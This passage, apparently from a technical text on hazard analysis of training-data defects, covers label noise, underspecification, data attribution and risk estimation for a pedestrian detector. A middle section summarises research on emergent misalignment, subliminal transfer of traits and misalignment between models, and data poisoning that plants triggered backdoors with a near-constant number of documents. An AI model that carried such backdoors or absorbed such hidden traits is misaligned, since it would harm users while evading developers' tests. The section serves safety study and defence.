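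These experiments are weaker evidence for a worksheet row, because the outcome was an overall score. For classification, Budach and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over the classes. In a diagnostic model, for example, a fall in that average would not show which patients the model now gets wrong, or whether it misses illness or reports illness in healthy patients. The damage was also random, like deleting blood-pressure readings from healthy and sick patients alike, whereas real gaps and errors tend to cluster.

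Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, came closer to testing the kind of claim a guideword team makes. They changed labels in 15 datasets in two ways. The first gave every label the same chance of being wrong. With the second, which they call biased noise, the errors fell on a particular group and mostly went in one direction. In their hypertension data, the group was people in poverty, about a quarter of the 216,411 records, and most of the errors changed positive labels to negative. A guideword team could write this as "other than" applied to the diagnoses of poor patients, and would expect the model to miss hypertension among them.

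Many of the 22 models coped well with random errors. One decision-tree method lost only a modest amount of performance with up to 40% random noise. The models were much less robust to biased noise, even below 10%. At 7% biased noise, the AUC of one neural network fell by 4.4% on average. These two figures come from different kinds of model, so comparing them doesn't show the exact size of the contrast, but Jackson and colleagues report the same pattern across their benchmark.

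Sometimes the overall score barely moved while the model treated groups more differently, so a team watching only that score could have concluded that the defect was harmless. In a dataset on unemployment, 30% biased noise increased one network's gap in predictive parity by 700%. Predictive parity compares how often the model's positive predictions are correct in each group. The gap became eight times as large, but it could have risen from 1 percentage point to 8 or from 5 to 40, so the percentage doesn't show how serious the result was.

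A worksheet row is most likely to be right when the team states whose labels are wrong and in which direction. The prediction "wrong labels cause low accuracy" is much vaguer, and random errors in a large dataset may barely reduce accuracy.

### The same defect in different models

Even a precisely described defect can affect some algorithms more than others. When Budach and colleagues added random errors to the prices in a dataset of 15,157 used cars, decision trees predicted prices much less accurately, but linear regression was almost unaffected. Linear regression fits one simple formula to all the cars, so errors above and below the true price largely cancel out. A decision tree can fit individual cars, including those with wrong prices. Linear regression also deteriorated on a smaller dataset of 1,460 houses with 79 features each, because there were too few houses to average out the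 errors.

Some defects had little effect. Classifiers trained with less than 40% of their values missing did not perform significantly worse, and most algorithms lost no more than 10% of their F1 score when a fifth of the training labels were wrong. Exact duplicates made little difference to most classifiers. The exception was a neural network trained on a dataset of only 1,000 credit records, which performed worse with just 5% duplication because each copied record had too much influence. The worksheet row would therefore have to include the size of the dataset for the prediction to be of much use.

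A few defects improved performance. OPTICS, an algorithm that groups similar records by looking for dense regions, did better on two datasets when the researchers added duplicates, because the copies made the groups denser. A team that had written "reduced performance" beside every deviation would be wrong about this one.

Whether a data defect has a visible effect also depends on what the team measures. Budach and colleagues advise, based on F1 scores, that developers can often skip careful class balancing. However, the clinical studies of rebalancing showed that one score can stay almost the same while the model's probabilities become much less accurate.

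### Different defects with the same symptom

Tracing an error back to its cause is no easier. Budach and colleagues found several kinds of damage that could reduce the F1 score by about 10%:

- A fifth of the training labels were wrong.
- The quality of the features in the test data had fallen to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This result applies to the linear models.
- A fifth of the test labels were wrong, so the score understated the performance of a sound model.

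An engineer cannot tell from a lower score alone whether to relabel the training data, improve the data that reach the model in use, or leave the model alone and correct the test. In a dataset of telephone customers, when 40% of the test labels were wrong, the model's measured score fell below that of a simple baseline, and developers might have scrapped a useful model.

A car that misses pedestrians at night presents the same difficulty. The training set may have too few night images, annotators may have overlooked people in the dark, or a blur filter may have removed the hardest photographs. All three could be true at once. The data may also be fine, and the fault may lie in a camera setting or a model too small for the task. A worksheet helps by listing possible causes, provided the team keeps checking after it finds a plausible one.

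### Defects that hide or offset one another

Testing defects one at a time cannot show what they do in combination. If each of six properties is either intact or damaged, a dataset has 2⁶ = 64 possible versions. Damaging one property at a time covers only seven of them, including the undamaged original.

In the experiments that damaged both training and test data, the F1 scores fell at first, then began to rise again as the share of wrong labels in both sets grew. The reason is clearest in an idealised case where a model can tell two classes apart perfectly, the same share of labels is reversed in both sets, and the model learns whichever label is more common for each kind of input.

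| Labels reversed in both sets | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |

The first and last rows have the same measured accuracy, but one model is always right and the other is always wrong. Most teams would notice if 90% of their labels were reversed. An unnoticed reversal is more plausible in a single slice of the data, for instance if one supplier of traffic-light images swapped the codes for red and green. The model would learn the swapped codes for that supplier's images and pass a test on more images from the same supplier.

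Budach and colleagues found that models coped better with gaps in the test data if the training data also had gaps. Filling gaps in the training data can therefore make a model worse if the data it receives in use is still incomplete. Suppose a hospital telephones thousands of patients to complete its training records, but clinic staff continue to skip some measurements. A model trained on the completed records may handle the clinic's incomplete ones worse than the old model did. The hospital would have made this repair if it had followed a worksheet row that listed missing training values as the deviation and complete records as the remedy.

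*The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025), which reports on more than 6,000 regression models, found that cleaning the training and test data differently sometimes improved the test score and could change which model developers would choose. The better score would be misleading if the data in use were in a different condition from the cleaned test data.

*QuAIL* (2026), a paper on training with corrupted data, makes the general point that data errors often have non-linear effects. A small error in an important feature can change predictions far more than a large error elsewhere. A single severity rating for "wrong value" is therefore almost meaningless until the guideword team knows which feature is wrong.

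### Different models from the same data

Two models trained on exactly the same data can also make different errors. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The models may differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

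A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores each chest X-ray by combining two signals, a shadow on the lung and a metal marker that one hospital places on the image:

Score = w × shadow + (1 − w) × marker

Each signal is either 1 or 0. In the training data, every ill patient has both the shadow and the marker, and no healthy patient has either. The score is therefore 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one, whatever the value of w. Neither training nor a test set from the same hospital can determine w.

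At a new hospital without markers, an ill patient's score is w. If doctors act on scores above 0.5, a model with w = 0.7 detects every ill patient and one with w = 0.3 misses them all. The data defect, a correlation between marker and disease, is the same for both. A guideword team could identify this defect and predict that the model will miss patients elsewhere, but the prediction would be correct only for the model with w = 0.3.

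Later results on tabular data are similar. Budach and colleagues ran their experiments with wrong training labels five times, each with the same share of wrong labels but a different random selection of them. On some datasets, the results of neural networks and support vector machines, another kind of classifier, varied widely between runs. Jackson and colleagues found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, seemed more robust to biased noise than boosted trees, but that this depended on tuning and came with more variation.

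The data defect still matters, because removing the correlation in the X-ray example would have forced both models to use the shadow. The worksheet row is better read as "this defect allows the model to miss patients elsewhere" than as "this defect makes it miss them".

### Narrow data with broad effects

So far, the predicted error has been close to the defect, as when wrong prices led to wrong price predictions. Research on language models has found cases where the effect is far from anything in the training data.

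Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this behaviour "misaligned" because it goes against what developers and users want, and "emergent" because the training data contained no examples of it.

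A guideword team would have easily found the defect, since a security expert can recognise insecure code. The team would then have listed the effect as "the model produces insecure code", which would have been correct but would have missed the more surprising danger.

The study's control makes the problem harder. Betley and colleagues trained other models on similar insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models did not become broadly misaligned. A team that chose "security of the code" as its parameter would have recorded the same deviation for both datasets, although only one made models broadly misaligned. The datasets differed in how the answer related to the request. If the intent were "the answer serves the user's purpose", the guideword "reverse" would separate them, but this is much easier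 to see after reading the results.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the effect is strong on some questions and weak on others. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. From these alone, they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The effect therefore depends partly on the starting model, which is not part of the fine-tuning data.

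They also compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the changes on training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on unrelated test questions. This fits the idea that narrow training shifts something the model uses for many purposes, but a safety team could not yet use it to predict which narrow dataset will have a broad effect.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether underspecification would let the same data produce a better-aligned model. For one narrow dataset, they varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that had learned the task equally well but was less misaligned. They found no strong example. In that case, at least, the data had a fairly consistent effect on the chosen starting model.

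### Traits hidden in ordinary numbers

A person can see that something is wrong with the data in emergent misalignment, but not in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the basic experiment. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the results. The numbers don't mention cats, but the student sometimes acquires the obsession and answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

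Cloud and colleagues reported that misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless trait like a fondness for cats. They found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, so it is not limited to one company's models.

The effect depends on more than the numbers. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. If this explanation is right, the same sequences could pass on a trait under one training method and be harmless under another. Developers could then avoid the problem by changing the method, but nobody could classify the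 dataset as defective without knowing how someone intended to train on it.

The effect was most reliable in OpenAI's models, but the explanation is hardest to check there because OpenAI does not publish the details of how its service fine-tunes models. The 2026 paper therefore concentrates on models that anyone can download.

### Counting documents instead of shares

Deliberate poisoning raises a different problem, the choice of parameter. An attacker may add documents to the training data to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents needed stays roughly the same regardless of dataset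 size. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion internal parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Their largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. If the same number of poisoned documents is enough for both, and documents are of similar length, the share of documents that must be poisoned is about 43 times smaller in the large one. If reviewers read a random sample of the small dataset that has a 10% chance of including a poisoned document, a sample of the same size from the large dataset would have a chance of about 0.24%.

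A team that applied "more" to the share of suspicious documents would therefore measure the wrong thing. A fixed percentage limit would permit 43 times as many poisoned documents in the larger dataset, although each additional one is no less dangerous. But the share is the right measure for randomly flipped labels, because the flip rates determine how far the decision threshold moves. The guideword needs a different parameter in each case because the mechanisms differ, and a team can learn the mechanism only from experiments.

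Testing the finished model on ordinary questions would not reveal a backdoor either, because a backdoor is designed to have no visible effect until its trigger appears. The evidence covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it does not show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in the largest commercial systems. Souly and colleagues do, however, see a reason for concern in larger models.

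### The same error in a different system

Even if a team predicted every model error correctly, it would still have to find out how each error affects the people who depend on the system. The consequences of a false alarm from the diabetes predictor, for example, vary between patients. According to Ryan Conmy and colleagues, an unnecessary prescription may cause nothing worse than dizziness or a cough, or it may cause angio-oedema, a dangerous swelling. Some patients would receive only advice on living more healthily.

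Missed cases depend just as much on the clinic. Suppose a model rates 5% of high-risk patients as low risk. In one clinic, nurses measure everyone's blood pressure anyway and catch 98% of these mistakes. In another, staff rely on the prediction and catch only 20%. The share of high-risk patients who go untreated is:

- First clinic: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000
- Second clinic: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 40 in 1,000

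The model, its training data and the defects in that data are the same at both clinics, but the second clinic has 40 times as many untreated patients. If repairing a defect reduced the model's miss rate from 5% to 4%, the second clinic would have 40 fewer untreated patients per 5,000, and the first would have one fewer. A team that looked only at the dataset could not decide whether the repair was urgent.

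The calculation optimistically assumes that the model does not affect the safeguard. A nurse who sees "low risk" on the screen may be less inclined to take a reading. Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out that clinicians may find it hard to know when to trust or overrule a prediction, particularly one they disagree with. If an error also discourages the check meant to catch it, estimating the two probabilities separately understates the risk.

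Other software can have the same role as the nurse. Ryan Conmy and colleagues mention the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle. The car did not recognise the bicycle consistently from the side, and its driving software could not predict her path quickly enough. The software might have had more time if recognition had been better, and better prediction might have made up for some of the poor recognition. Attributing the death to a single gap in a dataset would leave out the part played by slow prediction.

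Ryan Conmy and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood of a wrong prediction for each patient, so they looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage, from selecting the data to presenting the prediction, rather than putting a number on each row. This is sensible when the numbers are unavailable, but it gives a manager little help deciding which measure to pay for first.

### Whether plausible links are enough

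A defender of guideword analysis can reply that links between causes and consequences are many-to-many in process plants too. A faulty controller or a valve left open can cause high flow, which can flood one vessel and cool another. Engineers do not expect each consequence to have a unique cause. They use the worksheet to record links that are plausible enough to investigate, and then investigate them.

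This is a good reply to most of the evidence from tables and images. A team that finds no night photographs in a dataset has enough reason to collect some and to test the model in the dark, even if it doesn't know exactly how the model will fail. If the team expects missed pedestrians and finds false alarms instead, the row was still useful because it led to the test. The team can deal with many interactions in the same way, for example by testing the model with incomplete inputs as well as complete ones.

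Plausibility is a low standard for linking a data defect to a model hazard, since almost any defect could plausibly reduce accuracy. HILLS's rule of linking deviations that share a guideword does not narrow the choice much, and its two labelling rows both end in "low prediction accuracy". A link is more useful if it is specific enough to test. For example, "The model misses hypertension more often in poor patients, because their records wrongly show no hypertension" specifies a group, the direction of the effect and a comparison that someone could make. Confirming the link would still require separate experiments, but the team would know what result to look for.

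The comparison with a plant is also limited, because a team has no equivalent of known physics to rule out unlikely effects of a narrow dataset on a language model. Before 2025, a team would have had little reason to list "hostile answers to unrelated questions" as a consequence of training on insecure code rather than any of hundreds of other odd possibilities. Teams can now add it to their checklists, which will help with insecure code and perhaps with similar cases, such as bad medical advice.

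The reply fails completely when no reviewer could recognise the defect. Guidewords help people compare data with an intent, but the teacher's number sequences may satisfy every intent anyone would think to write for a list of numbers. They have the right length and format, and no value is missing. Applying "other than" or "as well as" to them would give even an expert team nothing to investigate.

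Ordinary data can also contain errors that look normal, such as a BMI of 37 typed as 27. A nurse could in principle weigh the patient again to find the correct value, but the number sequences have no correct continuation to compare with.

A team can partly get around this problem by moving the analysis to an earlier node. It can ask which model generated the numbers, what instructions that model had, and whether it shares a base model with the student, instead of examining the numbers themselves. The team can then apply the guideword "other than" to the generating model and get a deviation that people can recognise, namely that the data came from a model with an unwanted trait. In the cat experiment, anyone with the teacher's instructions could have found that deviation.

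This depends on records of origin, and on somebody knowing that the teacher has the trait. If developers have not noticed that a model is misaligned, the records will list it as an ordinary model and the numbers will look ordinary. The team could then find the defect only by testing the behaviour of the teacher or the student.

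## Testing whether a data deviation causes a hazard

A team can test most of the prediction in a worksheet row by experiment. First the team changes the training data and measures whether the model's errors change. Then it simulates the whole system to find out whether those errors put anyone in danger. Published results suggest what to expect, but a defect that badly affects one algorithm may hardly affect another, so the team needs results from its own model.

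### A row about night images

The example in this section is a pedestrian detector for a car that drives by day and at night. All numbers about the detector in this section are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | 50,000 images of pedestrians, including at least 10,000 night images from 250 drives |
| Parameter | Number of night images |
| Guideword | Less |
| Deviation | The dataset has only 1,000 night images, from 25 drives |
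| Predicted model error | The detector misses more pedestrians at night |
| Measure | Share of night encounters in which the detector reports the pedestrian too late for the car to stop |
| Existing safeguard | A radar that can brake the car without the camera |
| Hazard | The car is heading for a pedestrian and can no longer stop in time |

The measure counts encounters instead of images because a pedestrian appears in many images. Missing the pedestrian in a few of them does little harm if the detector finds the person in the next one.

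### Injecting the defect

To inject a shortage, the team needs a dataset without one. Suppose the developers collect 9,000 more night images for a trial, bringing the number of night images to 10,000. They then train the detector with 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000 night images, replacing the ones they remove with daytime images so that the dataset stays at 50,000 images. They remove whole drives because, if they removed images at random, the last 1,000 would come from nearly all 250 drives and would be more varied than the real dataset.

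They train five models at each dose. For each run, they change the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, and the selection of drives they keep. They test all 20 models on the same data, which includes 2,000 night encounters from other drives.

| Night images | Night miss rate in five runs | Mean at night | Mean by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2%, 3.6%, 3.7%, 4.6%, 4.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
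| 5,000 | 4.5%, 4.9%, 5.0%, 5.8%, 6.3% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 2,500 | 6.1%, 7.0%, 7.1%, 8.0%, 8.3% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.8%, 9.2%, 9.6%, 10.9%, 11.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |

The night miss rate rises at every step while the daytime rate hardly changes, which matches the prediction in the row. The full shortage adds 6 percentage points to the night miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 7.5.

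With one run at each dose, the team could have got 4.9% with 10,000 night images and 4.5% with 5,000, and concluded that fewer images were better. Real models also vary between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that runs identical except for the seed averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but some exceeded 95%.

The variation can be much larger under unfamiliar conditions, as with the underspecified models that D'Amour and colleagues described. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seeds. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on speech like their training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation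 of 28.8% across ten seeds in the share of inputs on which a network was provably stable against small changes. An earlier study it cites found a standard deviation of only 0.1% for ordinary accuracy. A stable overall score is therefore no evidence that the night miss rate is stable.

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found that changing how the data were divided affected the results more than changing the model's seed. The developers therefore keep the test set fixed and vary the drives.

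The test set must also be free of the injected defect; otherwise the test results may not show the harm to the model. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models trained and validated on data with the same systematic label errors appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong.

Removing one kind of data also raises the share of everything else, so a removal experiment needs a comparison. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic text. They then removed one kind at a time and compared the result with removing the same amount at random, using three seeds for each. The models solved 148 of 200 new problems after random removal, but none after the worked examples were removed. They solved 15 more problems when web text was removed, but this also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57.1%, which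 may explain the gain.

### Repairing the defect

The team can test the same link in the other direction by repairing the defect in the real dataset, retraining, and checking whether the predicted error falls. In the night example, the run with 10,000 images also serves as the repair. For wrong labels, the team would correct or remove the suspicious ones.

The test should also make the same change to randomly selected records. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used this control for label errors. If deleting 1,000 random records helps as much as deleting 1,000 suspicious ones, the wrong labels were probably not the cause.

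A repair that doesn't improve the model's score is harder to interpret. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to clean a dataset of 870,514 apps. Three detection methods agreed on 7,598 suspicious labels, but neither removing nor reversing them improved the model's AUC. The paper gives several possible reasons: the suspicious apps made up less than 1% of the data, some were difficult cases that the model needed, and the test set contained the same kind of errors. The repair could therefore have fixed a real defect without raising the AUC. A test limited to the affected slice, with carefully checked labels, would have been more likely to show a benefit.

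### Estimating effects without retraining

The night experiment takes 20 training runs for one row. Data attribution methods estimate how a model's output would change if certain training examples were removed, without retraining for every removal.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted one such method from statistics. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example t is:

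I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on z changes as the model's parameters change. H is the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model. With n training examples, removing z changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t) ÷ n. If this change is positive, z was helping to reduce the loss on t.

The mean of 100 readings can serve as a simple model to show how the approximation behaves. Suppose the mean is 50. If one reading of 149 is removed, the method predicts that the mean falls by 0.99, and it actually falls by 1.00. If 50 readings that average 60 are removed, the method predicts a fall of 5, but the mean actually falls by 10. The method predicts the right direction for the group but only half the true size, because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data.

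The same weakness affects a row about hundreds of night images. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples correlated well with the actual effects on real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off. They also proved that this correlation need not hold in general.

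The calculation takes a lot of computing power because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. A network with 10 million parameters would need 100 trillion entries, so all practical versions approximate it. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. In larger networks such as ResNet-50, the estimates are often wrong, according to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that in neural networks the methods approximate a different quantity from the effect of removal and retraining, but that this quantity can still help to find influential or mislabelled examples.

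Datamodels take the opposite approach and learn from a huge number of retrained models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained models on random subsets of a dataset, then fitted a formula that predicts the output for one test image:

Predicted output = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every training example i in the subset

Each θᵢ is the estimated contribution of one training example. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 models, each trained on half of the 50,000 training images. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99 for models trained on new subsets. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images made the model misclassify the test image.

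Each of these small models took 17 seconds to train, and one machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 a day, so all 300,000 would take about a week. If a pedestrian detector took one day to train on the same machine, training 300,000 of them would take over 800 years.

### How reliable attribution is in larger models

Researchers usually check attribution with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 is no better than chance. The score assumes that the effect of a subset is the sum of its members' effects, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out.

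In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) greatly improved these scores by calculating the influence through every step of training instead of approximating it. When they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the LDS was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The score fell as they removed more data. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects.

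For each output the team wants to explain, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. However, *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that one output can be the total loss over a test set. The team could therefore cover all its night encounters in one calculation, but it would have to use the loss instead of the miss rate because MAGIC needs an output that changes smoothly.

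Lee and colleagues found that the method worked much less well over a long training run than over short windows. The LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22 for a full run of 30,518 steps, which trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a larger model. Even in those windows, the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other seeds, although patterns for whole kinds of data did. For the night row, this suggests asking how much night images matter as a group rather than relying on a list of the most important ones.

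*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution finds the right examples. It trained language models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether attribution pointed to those sentences when the model had needed them. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 35% contained the right fact. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. Each model was trained with only one seed.

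In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. TRAK, a data attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 documents did. An ordinary keyword search still did well with 50. Driving footage could cause a similar problem, since it contains many nearly identical frames. Using a different loss function partly fixed the problem. On a separate benchmark, the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained with eight seeds. Accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss and by 8% with the original one.

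Attribution is therefore most useful for deciding which rows are worth a full experiment. A team could rank its data sources by their estimated effect on night encounters and retrain only for the top few. But attribution can score only existing examples. It can estimate the effect of removing the 1,000 night images or giving them more weight, but not the effect of adding 9,000 new ones, which would show people and roads absent from the current data.

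### From a missed pedestrian to a hazard

The injection experiment established that the shortage causes misses. How often these become hazardous depends on the traffic and on the radar:

Hazardous misses per year = night encounters per year × miss rate × share of misses that the radar does not catch

To estimate exposure, the team searches 2 million kilometres of night driving logs and finds 40 encounters in which a pedestrian entered the car's path. The fleet will drive 10 million kilometres a year at night, so the team expects 200 such encounters a year.

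To test the radar, the team recreates 200 encounters that the camera missed in a simulator, with the same speeds, distances and road surfaces. It reproduces the camera's failure and lets the radar and brakes respond. The car fails to stop in 30 cases, or 15%. The team then repeats all 200 with a normal camera detection, and the car stops every time, which shows that the missed detections caused the 30 failures.

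The radar's failure rate depends on which encounters are counted. It might be only 4% across all night encounters, but it is higher in the encounters that the camera has missed, because heavy rain or a parked van can make both sensors fail at once. Using 4% would have reduced the final estimate by almost three-quarters.

With 1,000 night images, the result is:

200 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 3.0 hazardous misses per year

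With 10,000 night images, it is:

200 × 0.04 × 0.15 = 1.2 hazardous misses per year

The shortage therefore accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.0 if the radar catches the same share of the remaining misses. Those misses could be the hardest ones, so the team should simulate them too.

Each of the three numbers is uncertain. The range for the miss rate applies to a model the developers have not yet trained, so it allows for a random seed that produces a higher miss rate than usual.

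| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% range | Main reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night encounters per year | 200 | 143 to 272 | The logs contain only 40 encounters |
| Miss rate | 10% | 6% to 14% | Seeds, selection of drives and size of the test set |
| Misses the radar does not catch | 15% | 11% to 21% | The team simulated only 200 misses |

Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.9 a year and multiplying the three highest gives 8.0, but all three estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. The ranges extend above and below the estimates by factors of roughly 1.4, 1.5 and 1.4. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is:

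exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)²)) ≈ 1.9

The estimate is then 3.0 hazardous misses a year, with a range of about 1.6 to 5.7. This range does not allow for faults in the simulator. If brakes work better on wet roads in the simulator than in reality, the true figure is higher, and simulating more encounters would not reveal it. The team would need to compare some of the simulated stops with stops on a test track. Experiments of this kind could supply probabilities like those that HILLS's Bayesian network needed.

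The team still has to decide whether three a year is tolerable. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring a system to be at least as safe overall as a human or an equivalent system without machine learning. For this car, the team could compare that rate with how often human drivers fail to stop in time on the same roads at night.

### When nobody can retrain the model

Many teams cannot run the injection experiment. Training may cost too much, or a supplier may own the data and deliver only a finished model. These teams can still estimate the hazard from the finished model's miss rate, because the calculation does not depend on what causes the misses. However, they lack the evidence that the shortage of night images is responsible.

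A night test of the finished model does not show whether a data deviation caused a high miss rate, since other factors can also cause one. Even with 10,000 night images, the detector missed twice as many pedestrians at night as by day, because people are harder to see in the dark.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's count of night images and drives | The data depart from the intent | Whether the model is worse as a result |
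| Night test of the finished model | The model misses more people at night | Whether the data are the cause |
| Injection experiment on a smaller model | A shortage can cause such misses | The size of the effect in the full model |
| Further training of the finished model with new night images | More night images reduce the misses | Whether including them from the start would have helped more |
| Attribution checked by retraining over a short window | Night images affect the model at that stage | Their effect over the whole of training |

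The worksheet should then include the model and dataset versions, the evidence obtained, and why nobody retrained the model. It should also mark the causal link as untested and include an event that would reopen the row, such as the next full training run, when adding a second arm to the experiment may take fewer resources.

If a supplier holds the training data, the team should ask for the number of images and separate drives in each condition, the labelling instructions, and the share of images that each filter removed. If the supplier refuses, the team should enter "unknown", because a blank cell could be mistaken for a pair that the team examined and found harmless. Alternatively, the supplier can run the injection experiment itself and send the models to the customer, who tests them on encounters that the supplier has never seen. This keeps the supplier's data private while making the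 test independent of the supplier.

The customer's own test set is useful even if the supplier shares nothing. If the model misses nobody in 300 independent night encounters, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate in such conditions is below about 1%. If the miss rate is too high, the manufacturer can add another sensor, lower the car's speed at night or restrict it to daytime, without knowing how many night images the supplier used.
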